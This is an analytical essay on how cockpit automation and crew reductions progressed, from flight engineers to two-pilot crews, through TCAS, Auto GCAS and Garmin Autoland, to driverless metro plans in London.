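Both sides had brought accident studies to the hearings, and no two agreed. In Boeing's figures, two-person jets had the better record. A critic at Western Airlines reclassified the same kind of accidents using the official investigators' findings on cause and got the opposite result. The task force therefore did its own count, which covered 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It called 74 of them crew-related because investigators had named a pilot or engineer as a cause or factor.

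| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in all accidents per departure was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. Three-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per hour. But two-person jets flew shorter trips, and most accidents happen near airports, so measuring accidents per hour disadvantages aircraft that take off and land more often.

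Other records were mixed. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often, while three-person crews reported more near collisions, at 25.17 per million departures compared with 15.09. Both figures come from voluntary reports, and a third observer may have noticed near collisions that two pilots would have missed. When a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37 per cent of cases. The task force also found 59 cases from the decade in which a crew member became incapacitated in flight. Of these, 49 were on three-person aircraft, and none of the 59 led to a fatal accident.

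The three members concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety." They said the same of the 757, 767 and A310 as designed, provided the aircraft passed their tests.

McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records statistically indistinguishable, and from this concluded that two-person aircraft were "at least as safe". The figures support a slightly weaker claim. With only 74 crew-related accidents, a modest advantage for either crew size could have gone undetected. The two groups of aircraft also differed in size and range, not only in crew size. Still, two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures in 14 years, so a large disadvantage would probably have shown up.

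### How two-person jets made way for more of them

The task force's reasoning is good evidence that one reduction helped bring about another. The FAA approved the DC-9-80 by amending the original DC-9's certificate, and compared the new jet's workload with an earlier two-person model's. Boeing used the two-person 737 as its workload standard for the 757 and 767. DC-9s, 737s and a British jet, the BAC-111, made almost all of those 19 million departures. Without these smaller jets, supporters of a two-person 767 would have had test flights and predictions to cite, but no airline record.

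Better computers and displays were also a shared cause of the smaller crews, since every manufacturer was gaining access to them. Airbus was then designing the A310 for a crew of two. Boeing said its automatic systems could run and monitor the aircraft's equipment more reliably than a third person could. Two-person wide-body jets might therefore have come eventually even if the DC-9 had carried an engineer, though the case for them would have been harder to make in 1981.

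Attitudes seem to have changed as well. McLucas and colleagues noticed in conversation that pilots used to three-person aircraft tended to doubt that two-person flying was as safe, while pilots used to two-person aircraft tended to think it was. This fits Volokh's suggestion that a first step changes what people think of the next. Once an airline has bought two-person jets, its pilots spend years learning that the work is manageable, and fewer of them object to the next such aircraft. The evidence is thin, because the task force gave no numbers and pilots who disliked two-person flying may have avoided it. By the same reasoning, habit can also work against change, since a pilot who has only ever flown with a colleague will probably doubt that one person is enough.

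Boeing had planned to certify the 767 with a three-person cockpit in July 1982 and a two-person version the following February. After the task force reported, Boeing rebuilt the early aircraft for two pilots before delivering them. The expensive conversion suggests that airlines had wanted two-person aircraft all along and that the lack of approval had held them back more than the technology had.

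ALPA accepted the result and now defends two-pilot crews as firmly as it once defended three-pilot crews. Freeze says the union agreed only after rigorous testing had proved two-pilot crews safe. A critic could answer that people get used to whatever they have. The accident figures support the union's explanation, but the union would also have changed its mind if both explanations were true.

### Why the number stopped at two

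No airliner has gone from two pilots to one in the forty years since, partly because the second pilot is the backup if the first is incapacitated. The third crew member was an extra margin of safety on top of that backup. In 1981 the manufacturers argued that if one pilot collapsed, the other could take over with everything within reach. Opponents of single-pilot airliners can use the same argument today.

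In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a study for the European regulator EASA, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite US accident data on pilots who became incapacitated between 1980 and 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in every one the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers may never appear in accident data, but it is hard to explain the whole difference this way.

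Single-pilot flying also lacks a record equivalent to the DC-9's. One pilot can legally fly a number of small jets, and some of these jets can now make an emergency landing automatically. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for airliners, partly because fewer people would die in a crash, so their record provides little evidence about whether one pilot could match two on an airliner. Single-pilot flying in small jets has also had a setback. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the FAA withdrew its permission for single-pilot flights in certain Cessna Citation jets. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reported that a month later the agency was considering another way to allow them.

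The law is also a greater obstacle than it was in 1981, when Boeing and Douglas needed only to satisfy an existing workload test. European certification rules contain much the same test, but a separate operating rule requires two pilots on large airliners regardless of workload. A manufacturer that passed the test with one pilot would still have to persuade the regulator to change that rule.

The engineering is harder too, because an airliner with a single pilot has to stay safe if that pilot dies during takeoff. Rutten and colleagues conclude that it would have to be able to fly, choose an airport and land by itself, so in practice it would be capable of autonomous flight. To save one salary, an airline would need most of the technology for an airliner with no pilot at all. This makes single-pilot flight unstable in the way Volokh describes for his street cameras, because an airline that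 had bought such an aircraft would have good reason to question whether it still needed the remaining pilot.

Organised opposition has stopped at least one attempt. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a provision to fund research into cargo aircraft with one pilot or a remote pilot. According to Freeze, ALPA's supporters sent Congress more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours, and the final law left out the provision.

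For most of these forty years, nobody could have built an airliner that could fly safely by itself if its pilot fell unconscious, so this plateau is weaker evidence of human restraint than its length suggests. The Victoria line is a clearer example of restraint, because it kept an operator in the cab for half a century while driverless metros were running elsewhere.

### A proposal for one pilot at a time

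Manufacturers have meanwhile asked for a smaller change, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Both pilots would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but during cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots could then operate with two. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, but an eMCO rest would last two hours or more.

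EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as normal flying. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of European pilots, two simulator experiments and, according to EASA, workshops. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at sleep, fatigue and boredom. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested how a lone pilot handled failures and emergencies. The researchers then compared one pilot with two in about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking.

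They could not show that eMCO would be as safe, and identified five main problems.

- **Incapacitation.** In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of it, and pilots would probably reject sensors attached to their bodies. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that could be 14 minutes too late, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.
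- **Fatigue and drowsiness.** In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Sleep inertia.** People are groggy after waking, and earlier research suggests this can last up to 35 minutes. In an emergency the resting pilot might have to help at once. In the A350 experiment most pilots found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period.
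- **Cross-checks.** A lone pilot has nobody to catch a mistake. One participant who was dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error came to light only when the other pilot returned.
- **Physiological needs.** A pilot alone at the controls cannot leave for the toilet. Healthy pilots go about every two hours on average, and the experiments assumed solo periods of two and a half.

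A sudden loss of cabin pressure causes several of these problems at once. At 35,000 feet a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

Some results were more favorable to the idea. Lone pilots in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. A fire while one pilot was asleep would have been a harder and more informative test.

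EASA concluded that, within the limits of the research, eMCO had not been sufficiently shown to be equally safe, which is a narrower finding than that eMCO is unsafe. The researchers started from today's cockpits, and the manufacturers had not told them how the new systems would work.

Both decisions depended largely on the burden of proof. The task force declined to require a third crew member in 1981, when the figures could not show whether two people were better or worse than three. In 2025, the evidence could not show that one pilot was as good as two, and EASA declined to drop the second. Inconclusive evidence favored a crew of two each time because two-person crews were already in service. That may be reasonable, since only an existing arrangement has a record, but it also means that any arrangement airlines establish next would have the same advantage.

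### The manufacturers and the unions in 2026

According to Rutten and colleagues, manufacturers argue that airliners are already automated enough for one pilot to manage the cruise, given better systems, new procedures and extra training. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed aims that closely match the objections: detecting incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and error, and allowing a safe toilet break. Pilots might also get more chances to sleep, although the researchers could not tell whether this would make them less tired.

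Fatigue is a problem even with two pilots. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* describes a survey by the European pilots' association, the ECA, in which three in four pilots reported having nodded off in the cockpit. Supporters of eMCO can cite that figure to argue for scheduling proper rest, and opponents to argue against ever leaving a tired pilot alone.

The savings are less certain than either side assumes. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let two pilots work longer duty periods, and they saw no sign that regulators would. New systems and training would also cost money.

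Manufacturers described eMCO to the researchers as a basis for more autonomous operations, possibly including flights with a single pilot from start to finish. In 2021, according to Freeze, Airbus's chief executive had already called the A350 freighter a "candidate" for single-pilot flying. As at Diablo Canyon, the people who say most clearly that one step leads to the next are those who want both steps.

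In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined Safety Starts with 2, a campaign for two-pilot crews led by ALPA and the international pilots' federation. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes this as the first time that cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers have joined pilots on the issue. Unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers had voted in 2024 to oppose eMCO and any later cut in crews. Sara Nelson, who chairs the ITF's aviation section, called the proposal "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, said that two pilots check each other's work and share the workload, and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated.

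In 1981 some pilots' associations sided with the manufacturers, and the union at American Airlines took a position in between. The present alliance looks more like the reaction Schraub describes, in which one side's gains lead its opponents to organise. The unions lost the third cockpit seat, and they are defending the second earlier and with more allies.

Their campaign also contains a slippery-slope argument. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* warns, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower," and adds that keeping two pilots protects everyone else. Volokh would ask how one step would lead to the next. A system that monitors a pilot's eyelids does nothing to replace a baggage handler, so the link would have to be weaker bargaining power or greater public acceptance of fewer staff, rather than the technology itself. Either is possible, but the loss of the flight engineer did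 not lead to airliners without cabin crew or airports without controllers.

The narrower argument, that solo cruising would make single-pilot flights more likely, is much stronger. Thousands of flights with one pilot at the controls would produce the kind of record that the DC-9 and 737 produced for two-person crews. Manufacturers would develop the monitoring systems that a single-pilot airliner also needs, and pilots would get used to being alone.

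EASA says it will now concentrate on a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and watch for drowsiness and incapacitation. It will still consider smaller crews, but only if these systems prove their benefit in normal two-pilot flying. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for each area of aviation, as developers showed AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne.

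The unions say they want technology that supports two pilots, and EASA proposes to develop it. If the monitoring works, two-pilot flights will become safer and the manufacturers will have better evidence for removing one of the pilots. If it misses too many drowsy pilots or raises too many false alarms, those flights will be evidence for keeping both.

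## Did cockpit warning systems go on to take control?

Airliners have kept two pilots for forty years, but some of their cockpit warning systems have gained authority in that time. Collision and ground alarms at first gave pilots instructions, and on some aircraft the system can now carry out the manoeuvre itself. This is the closest parallel in aviation to an AI adviser whose owners later let it act. By comparison, automatic systems have landed airliners since the 1960s, and pilots still supervise them.

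### How TCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft without help from the ground. The United States began requiring it on airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, after a series of accidents and near misses. Europe followed in 2000. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, explains how TCAS works.

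TCAS sends a radio query to the transponder of each aircraft in range, and the transponder replies with the aircraft's altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Every second, the computer recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, a loudspeaker announces "traffic, traffic" if they are on course to pass too close in less than 48 seconds, and at 35 seconds it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or adjust the vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

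In the original design, the pilot then switches off the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre by hand within five seconds. The BFU called the system "semi-automatic" because it cannot prevent a collision without human help. It is an advisory system, but the pilot has very little left to decide.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev airliner were crossing southern Germany at the same altitude. Their controller, in Zurich, was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and part of the radar's conflict warning for maintenance. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, seven seconds before TCAS issued them a command to climb.

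| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS announces "descend" | The crew begins to descend as TCAS announces "climb" |
| 34 | The pilot switches off the autopilot and descends | |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
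| 22 | TCAS calls for a faster descent | |
| 13 | The crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear | |
| 8 | | TCAS calls for a faster climb |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude, so they never met this condition.

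One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The airline's manual supported the captain, since it treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* says that American rules already required pilots to follow TCAS, while the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) rules did not address the question. The BFU, however, found that ICAO's documents contradicted each other. A letter to member states said to follow the advisory, while the operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement.

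The BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be dangerous. This makes sense because the two TCAS computers had coordinated their instructions, while the controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until the radar screen updated, 16 seconds after its crew heard "descend". In the BFU's view, the pilots had "no better basis" for a decision than TCAS. A similar conflict had already nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright, after a trainee controller contradicted a TCAS instruction.

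ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, so that TCAS instructions took priority over the controller's and pilots had much less freedom to disagree with TCAS. The change gave TCAS more authority without requiring new equipment. Pilots still moved the controls, so TCAS would have had the same level on EASA's scale before and after.

### Letting the autopilot respond

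In 2009 EASA certified a function on the Airbus A380 that connects TCAS to the autopilot. FlightGlobal reported that if the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory arrives, it flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it. If the pilot is flying by hand, guidance bars on the display show how far to raise or lower the nose.

Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) traces the autopilot's ability to follow TCAS advisories back to the Überlingen collision. When the function was new, an Airbus engineer gave more everyday reasons for it in the company's *Safety First* (2009). Advisories startled pilots, who had to switch off the autopilot and use an unfamiliar technique under stress. Some reacted late or in the wrong direction, and others pulled so hard that they injured people in the cabin. With the function, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed just inside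 the range that TCAS marks as safe, then returns the aircraft towards its assigned altitude. The crew can disconnect it at any time.

That last provision means the function might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew had switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to obey the controller, and a crew that also put the controller first could have done the same in an Airbus. The change in the rules dealt with that choice more directly.

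Researchers at Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, later measured how well pilots follow TCAS. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours, to assess 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, crews responded correctly to 58.7 per cent of them. The figure for plain "climb" and "descend" instructions was 33.7 per cent. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, quoted a worse overall result from the research, in which pilots followed 38 per cent of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction in 34 per cent of cases.

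Figures like these depend heavily on how compliance is measured. Pilots are expected to react within five seconds, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who took the full five seconds, as the designers assumed, would therefore narrowly fail a test at eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allowed for this, and also checked the aircraft after 12 and 16 seconds. Measured compliance with some instructions was higher, but crews still often failed to follow "climb" and "descend" correctly.

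Lack of practice probably explains part of this. The data contained one initial advisory for roughly every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. An autopilot does not need practice, and in trials in Toulouse in 2011, an automatic response cut the delay to four seconds at most. SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme, describes the trials in *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*.

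*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that an automatic response to these advisories made full compliance more common overall, but greatly reduced compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because they distrusted a manoeuvre that seemed to take them towards the danger.

Crews who have the function mostly use it. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of resolution advisories. Airlines have been slower to adopt it on older aircraft. It is standard on every A350 and A380, on A330s built since 2012 and on A320s built since 2017, but *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that about a third of the A320 and A330 fleets had it in September 2021. Some of the others already had all the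 necessary equipment, and the airline only had to activate the function.

Twelve years after certification, many operators had still not taken the next step, even though the hardware was installed and the safety case was strong. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which an easy next step soon follows. Some manufacturers also did not follow Airbus. In 2020 Albright noted that pilots of the Gulfstream G650, a business jet, still had to disconnect the autopilot to respond.

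### From "pull up" to pulling up

Airlines began fitting ground-proximity warning systems in the 1970s, after many crashes in which crews had flown working aircraft into the ground. Early versions measured the height above the terrain directly below, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. Since the 1990s, newer versions have compared the aircraft's position with a stored map. Both kinds play a recorded voice saying "pull up", but the pilot has to make the aircraft climb.

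The US Air Force has gone further with its fighters. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite navigation, a terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict a crash. *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* (Host) reports that the system prompts the pilot first. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft clear and hands control back. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, says the pilot can override the system but does not have to do anything to trigger it.

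The system was given control mainly because a warning cannot help a pilot who is unable to respond. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness when a tight turn drains blood from the brain, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice an alarm. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

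The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In 2020, Defense One put the total at ten pilots, so the two counts may date from different times. Both come from organisations that developed the system, and a "save" depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt in some cases, such as one described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, where a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the F-16 upright and recovered it.

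The Air Force originally planned to add Auto GCAS to the F-35 in about 2026, but began in 2019. An officer quoted by Mönch, a defence publisher, cited the lives and aircraft already saved in the F-16 as a reason to expect the same in the F-35. The record of a system that takes control on one aircraft thus supported its use on another, though the system could do no more than before. The Air Force Research Laboratory has also combined Auto GCAS with a system that avoids other aircraft. The combined version would do more, but the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* describes it only as close to entering service.

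Airliners have no well-known equivalent of Auto GCAS, and their crews still fly the escape manoeuvre after a ground warning. Part of the reason may be that airliners cannot pull up as sharply as fighters. An F-16 can withstand about nine times the force of gravity, so Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment, when almost no pilot would still be flying towards the ground on purpose. Most airliners are designed for about two and a half times the force of gravity, so an automatic recovery would have to begin much earlier, when a crew might still have a good reason for its course. A false alarm could also throw passengers around the cabin. Airline pilots are also much less likely than fighter pilots to black out, and each has a colleague who can respond.

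### Automatic landing and the King Air in Colorado

Automatic landing also grew out of equipment that only gave guidance. Radio beams at the end of a runway moved needles on an instrument, and the pilot steered to keep the needles centred. Engineers then connected the same signals to the autopilot. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight, at Heathrow. Fog prompted the change, because a pilot who sees the runway only in the last seconds has no time to correct the approach by hand.

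Sixty years later, airlines still use automatic landing mainly in poor visibility, at suitably equipped airports and within wind limits. Two pilots monitor the landing and can abort it, and in good weather they usually land by hand. Automation has stayed at this supervised stage even though it performs one of the hardest parts of the flight.

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, needs no supervision. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears unable to fly. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency to air traffic control by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. Approvals began in 2020 with the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. Later approvals include Cirrus's piston-engined SR series and conversions of older Beechcraft King Airs. These aircraft need only one pilot, so if that pilot is incapacitated,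 there may be nobody else aboard who can land.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. King Air Magazine reported that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received the system only that February. Both pilots aboard were conscious, although early accounts, such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, described a pilot who could no longer fly. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* explains that the cabin had lost pressure at about 23,000 feet and that the system activated automatically. The pilots put on oxygen masks and, after some confusion, decided to leave the system in control because the flying conditions were complex.

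Nobody was hurt, and *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes the operator praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment". The landing shows that the system can complete its task outside a test, but not how well it performs when nobody aboard could take over if it made a mistake.

### Did the warnings make the acting systems possible?

TCAS is the clearest evidence that an advisory system helped bring about one that acts. The Airbus function takes its target vertical speed directly from TCAS, and the company described it as an "add-on" to the existing system. Without TCAS, the autopilot would have had no instruction to follow. TCAS's record as an advisory system also helped justify automating the response. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* first states that TCAS had reduced the risk of collision, then gives pilots' inexact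 responses as the reason to link it to the autopilot.

A record of people failing to follow advice can be used to argue for removing them from the response, but people sometimes have a good reason to ignore advice. German guidance at the time of the Überlingen collision let a pilot stay on course after seeing the other aircraft and judging that no change was necessary. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews departed from the advisories. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol acknowledged that it had too few cases to reach statistically significant conclusions about the effect on safety.

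The link is weaker for the other devices. Ground warnings established the idea of an automatic alarm, but the case for Auto GCAS rested on deaths that no alarm could have prevented, and it might have succeeded without an earlier warning system. Garmin Autoland had no advisory version because an unconscious pilot cannot follow advice on how to land. Its makers relied on autopilots and navigation equipment that pilots had long supervised, but in this scheme it counts as starting at a higher level. Refusing an advisory tool would do little to prevent an autonomous system meant to replace someone who cannot act.

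### Emergency powers in normal flight

In most of these cases the machine gained control for less than a minute, or for a single landing. The TCAS function cannot choose a route, and Auto GCAS does not fly the mission. Pilots' organisations could accept such narrow powers more easily than a smaller crew. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, set conditions for automatic avoidance rather than rejecting it, including that pilots should be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand. FlightGlobal reported that TCAS's successor, ACAS Xa, will also give pilots familiar displays.

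The role of TCAS has expanded slightly. Many resolution advisories occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying just above or below that altitude, because TCAS cannot detect that the first aircraft is about to level off. Airbus therefore added a function that makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent as soon as the earlier "traffic" alert sounds. TCAS information now alters a routine manoeuvre before there is an emergency, though it only makes the aircraft more gently approach an altitude the crew had already chosen.

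The pilots in the King Air landing also extended the use of an emergency system, by their own decision. Garmin designed Autoland mainly for an aircraft with nobody able to fly it, but in its first real emergency, two people who could have taken over chose to let it continue. That may well have been the safest choice, but it shows that a system's formal limits do not fully determine how much people will let it do, especially once it is already flying the aircraft and they have other problems to deal with.

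## Did automatic train operation lead to trains without drivers?

Metros are a good place to check whether long experience with supervised automation tends to lead to autonomous operation. On some lines a computer has driven every train, all day, for decades, while an operator sits in the cab and works the doors. An automatic landing, by comparison, controls an airliner for only a few minutes. Metro lines with no staff on board the trains (GoA4) have spread quickly since 2000, but most of these lines never had drivers.

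### How a train drives itself

The most basic layer is automatic train protection. Trackside equipment sends each train its speed limit and stopping point. The driver still does all the driving, but an onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal.

Automatic train operation adds a computer that controls the motors and brakes to drive the train to the next station and stop it at a mark on the platform. The computer must stay within the limits that the protection system sets, so a fault in the driving software is more likely to cause a missed stopping mark than a collision. In communications-based train control (CBTC), a newer kind of signalling, trains report their positions by radio and the system keeps recalculating how far each one can safely go, so trains can run closer together. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*, from the international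 association of public transport operators and suppliers, found that 72 per cent of the world's fully automated metro length used CBTC.

Lines with operators also use CBTC for driving, so GoA4 lines differ from them in how the operator's other jobs are done. The operator checks that nobody has a coat caught in the doors, looks out for people who have fallen onto the track, and leads passengers to safety if the train stops in a smoky tunnel. A railway that removes the operator has to find another way to do each of these jobs, and software can do only part of the work.

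Most fully automated lines keep people off the track with doors along the platform edge. In 2018, UITP counted such doors at 77 per cent of these lines' stations. Other lines, including Nuremberg's, use sensors that detect a person or object on the track and stop the train. In an emergency, staff have to reach the train from the nearest station, and passengers who climb out by themselves need somewhere safe to walk, so new metro tunnels have a walkway. Bull estimates that widening the Central line's tunnels to fit one would cost billions of pounds, including the disruption to London.

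Platform doors are also hard to add to an old station, because they have to line up with the doors of every train that stops there. At Turnham Green in west London, Piccadilly and District line trains may need to use the same platforms, but their doors are in different places. At Bank, the platforms curve so sharply that straight carriages cannot sit flush against them. Transport for London's *Platform Edge Doors* estimates the cost of adding the doors on three lines.

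| Line | Platforms | Doors | Strengthening and levelling platforms | Total, including other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 107 | £145m | £181m | £371m |
| Piccadilly | 99 | £144m | £106m | £274m |
| Waterloo & City | 4 | £3m | £6m | £9m |

These figures are in 2019 prices and exclude signalling changes and any allowance for risk. Preparing the platforms would cost about as much as the doors.

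### Half a century of forecasts in London

London's transport managers were interested in trains without crews long before they had automatic trains with operators. London Reconnections' *Automatic for the People* describes a driverless underground railway that began carrying mail in 1927, and a 1930s proposal to run passenger trains without staff on the short Aldwych branch. The Ministry of Transport rejected it in 1935, partly because nobody would be on board to deal with smoke. The Press' *Automation In New Tube* (1962) reported that the Victoria line, which London was about to start building, might have fully automatic trains with no drivers.

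The Victoria line opened in 1968 with one operator on each train. According to *London's New Victoria Line*, a newspaper report from that year, the operator closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train drove itself to the next station. Other Underground trains generally also carried a guard, who worked the doors. Automatic driving made it easier for one person to do both jobs, which helped remove the guard but left the driver in place.

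The early equipment was not good enough to run without supervision. London Reconnections says that the line could run no more than 28.5 trains an hour, although 30 was possible with manual driving. Trains often failed to stop at the right place, and operators had to brake by hand to keep them from running past the platform. Once, when a train would not start, the operator stepped onto the platform to check the doors, and the train left with its passengers and no crew.

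By January 1980 the engineers were confident enough to run a Central line train between two suburban stations with no crew or paying passengers. The Evening Standard forecast "Driverless Tubes in service by 1990" and expected almost the whole network to be fully automatic by 2010. According to Londonist, the Central line did not finish converting to automatic driving, with an operator still on board, until 2001.

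Forecasts of driverless Tube trains continued in the 2010s. *TfL sees driverless future for the Tube* (Local Transport Today, 2011) reported that Mike Brown, the Underground's managing director, thought it "very unlikely" that London would buy trains with conventional cabs after one more order. Boris Johnson, then the mayor, promised driverless trains within a decade during his 2012 election campaign. Later that year, Railnews (2012) reported that London Underground had cancelled some preliminary test runs and might return to the idea in the 2020s. Victoria line trains still had operators in their cabs in 2026.

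A newspaper may exaggerate, but Brown ran the Underground and would have had a large part in the decision. These forecasts failed, which shows that even an organisation that has publicly said it wants the next step may not take it.

### Why the operators stayed

In 2020 somebody leaked TfL's business case for driverless trains to ASLEF, the drivers' union. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reported that converting the whole network to GoA4 would cost more than £7 billion. TfL expected lower running costs and extra fares to recover only about a fifth of the investment, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion, and no single line would cover its costs.

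The case for removing drivers was also much weaker than the case for signalling upgrades that kept them. Hawkins summarises the reasons in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*. Most of the benefit of upgrading a line came from automatic driving, which London was already installing with operators in the cab. Passengers would gain from platform doors and level boarding, but TfL could provide those without removing staff from the train. GoA4 might also slow the service, because trains would have to wait at each station for the platform doors to close and the gap fillers to retract.

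Automatic driving had already delivered most of the benefits of full automation, so only a small additional benefit was left to justify the large expense of the last stage. Similarly, a warning system can leave few accidents for automatic control to prevent.

Removing the operator would not even have saved all of the operator's wages. TfL thought that its deep tunnels, with no walkways and long distances between some stations, pointed to keeping an attendant on board. The attendant would need fewer qualifications than a driver, but most of the staff savings would disappear. The savings were modest to begin with. London Reconnections estimated that a Piccadilly line with 100 trains would need about four drivers for each, at £60,000 a year, or

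100 × 4 × £60,000 = £24 million a year

Fitting platform doors on the line, including the work on the platforms, would have cost £274 million, more than eleven years of those wages.

The government wanted driverless trains, but a study led by its own Department for Transport also found that they would be expensive. That helps answer the suspicion that TfL, which was arguing with the government about money when it wrote the business case, had made them look expensive. The government's 2021 funding agreement required studies of the Piccadilly and the Waterloo & City lines. CiTTi Magazine's *TfL's driverless train plans shelved* quotes a written answer from November 2024 in which the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said that the study had found a cost of billions of pounds per line and that work on the idea would stop.

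Khan also said that conversion would be most practicable when a line was due for new trains, signalling and platform doors at the same time. This helps explain why the government chose those two lines, which still had manual driving in 2021 when several others had automatic driving. The government apparently cared more about whether a line was small or already due for new equipment than about how close it was to full automation.

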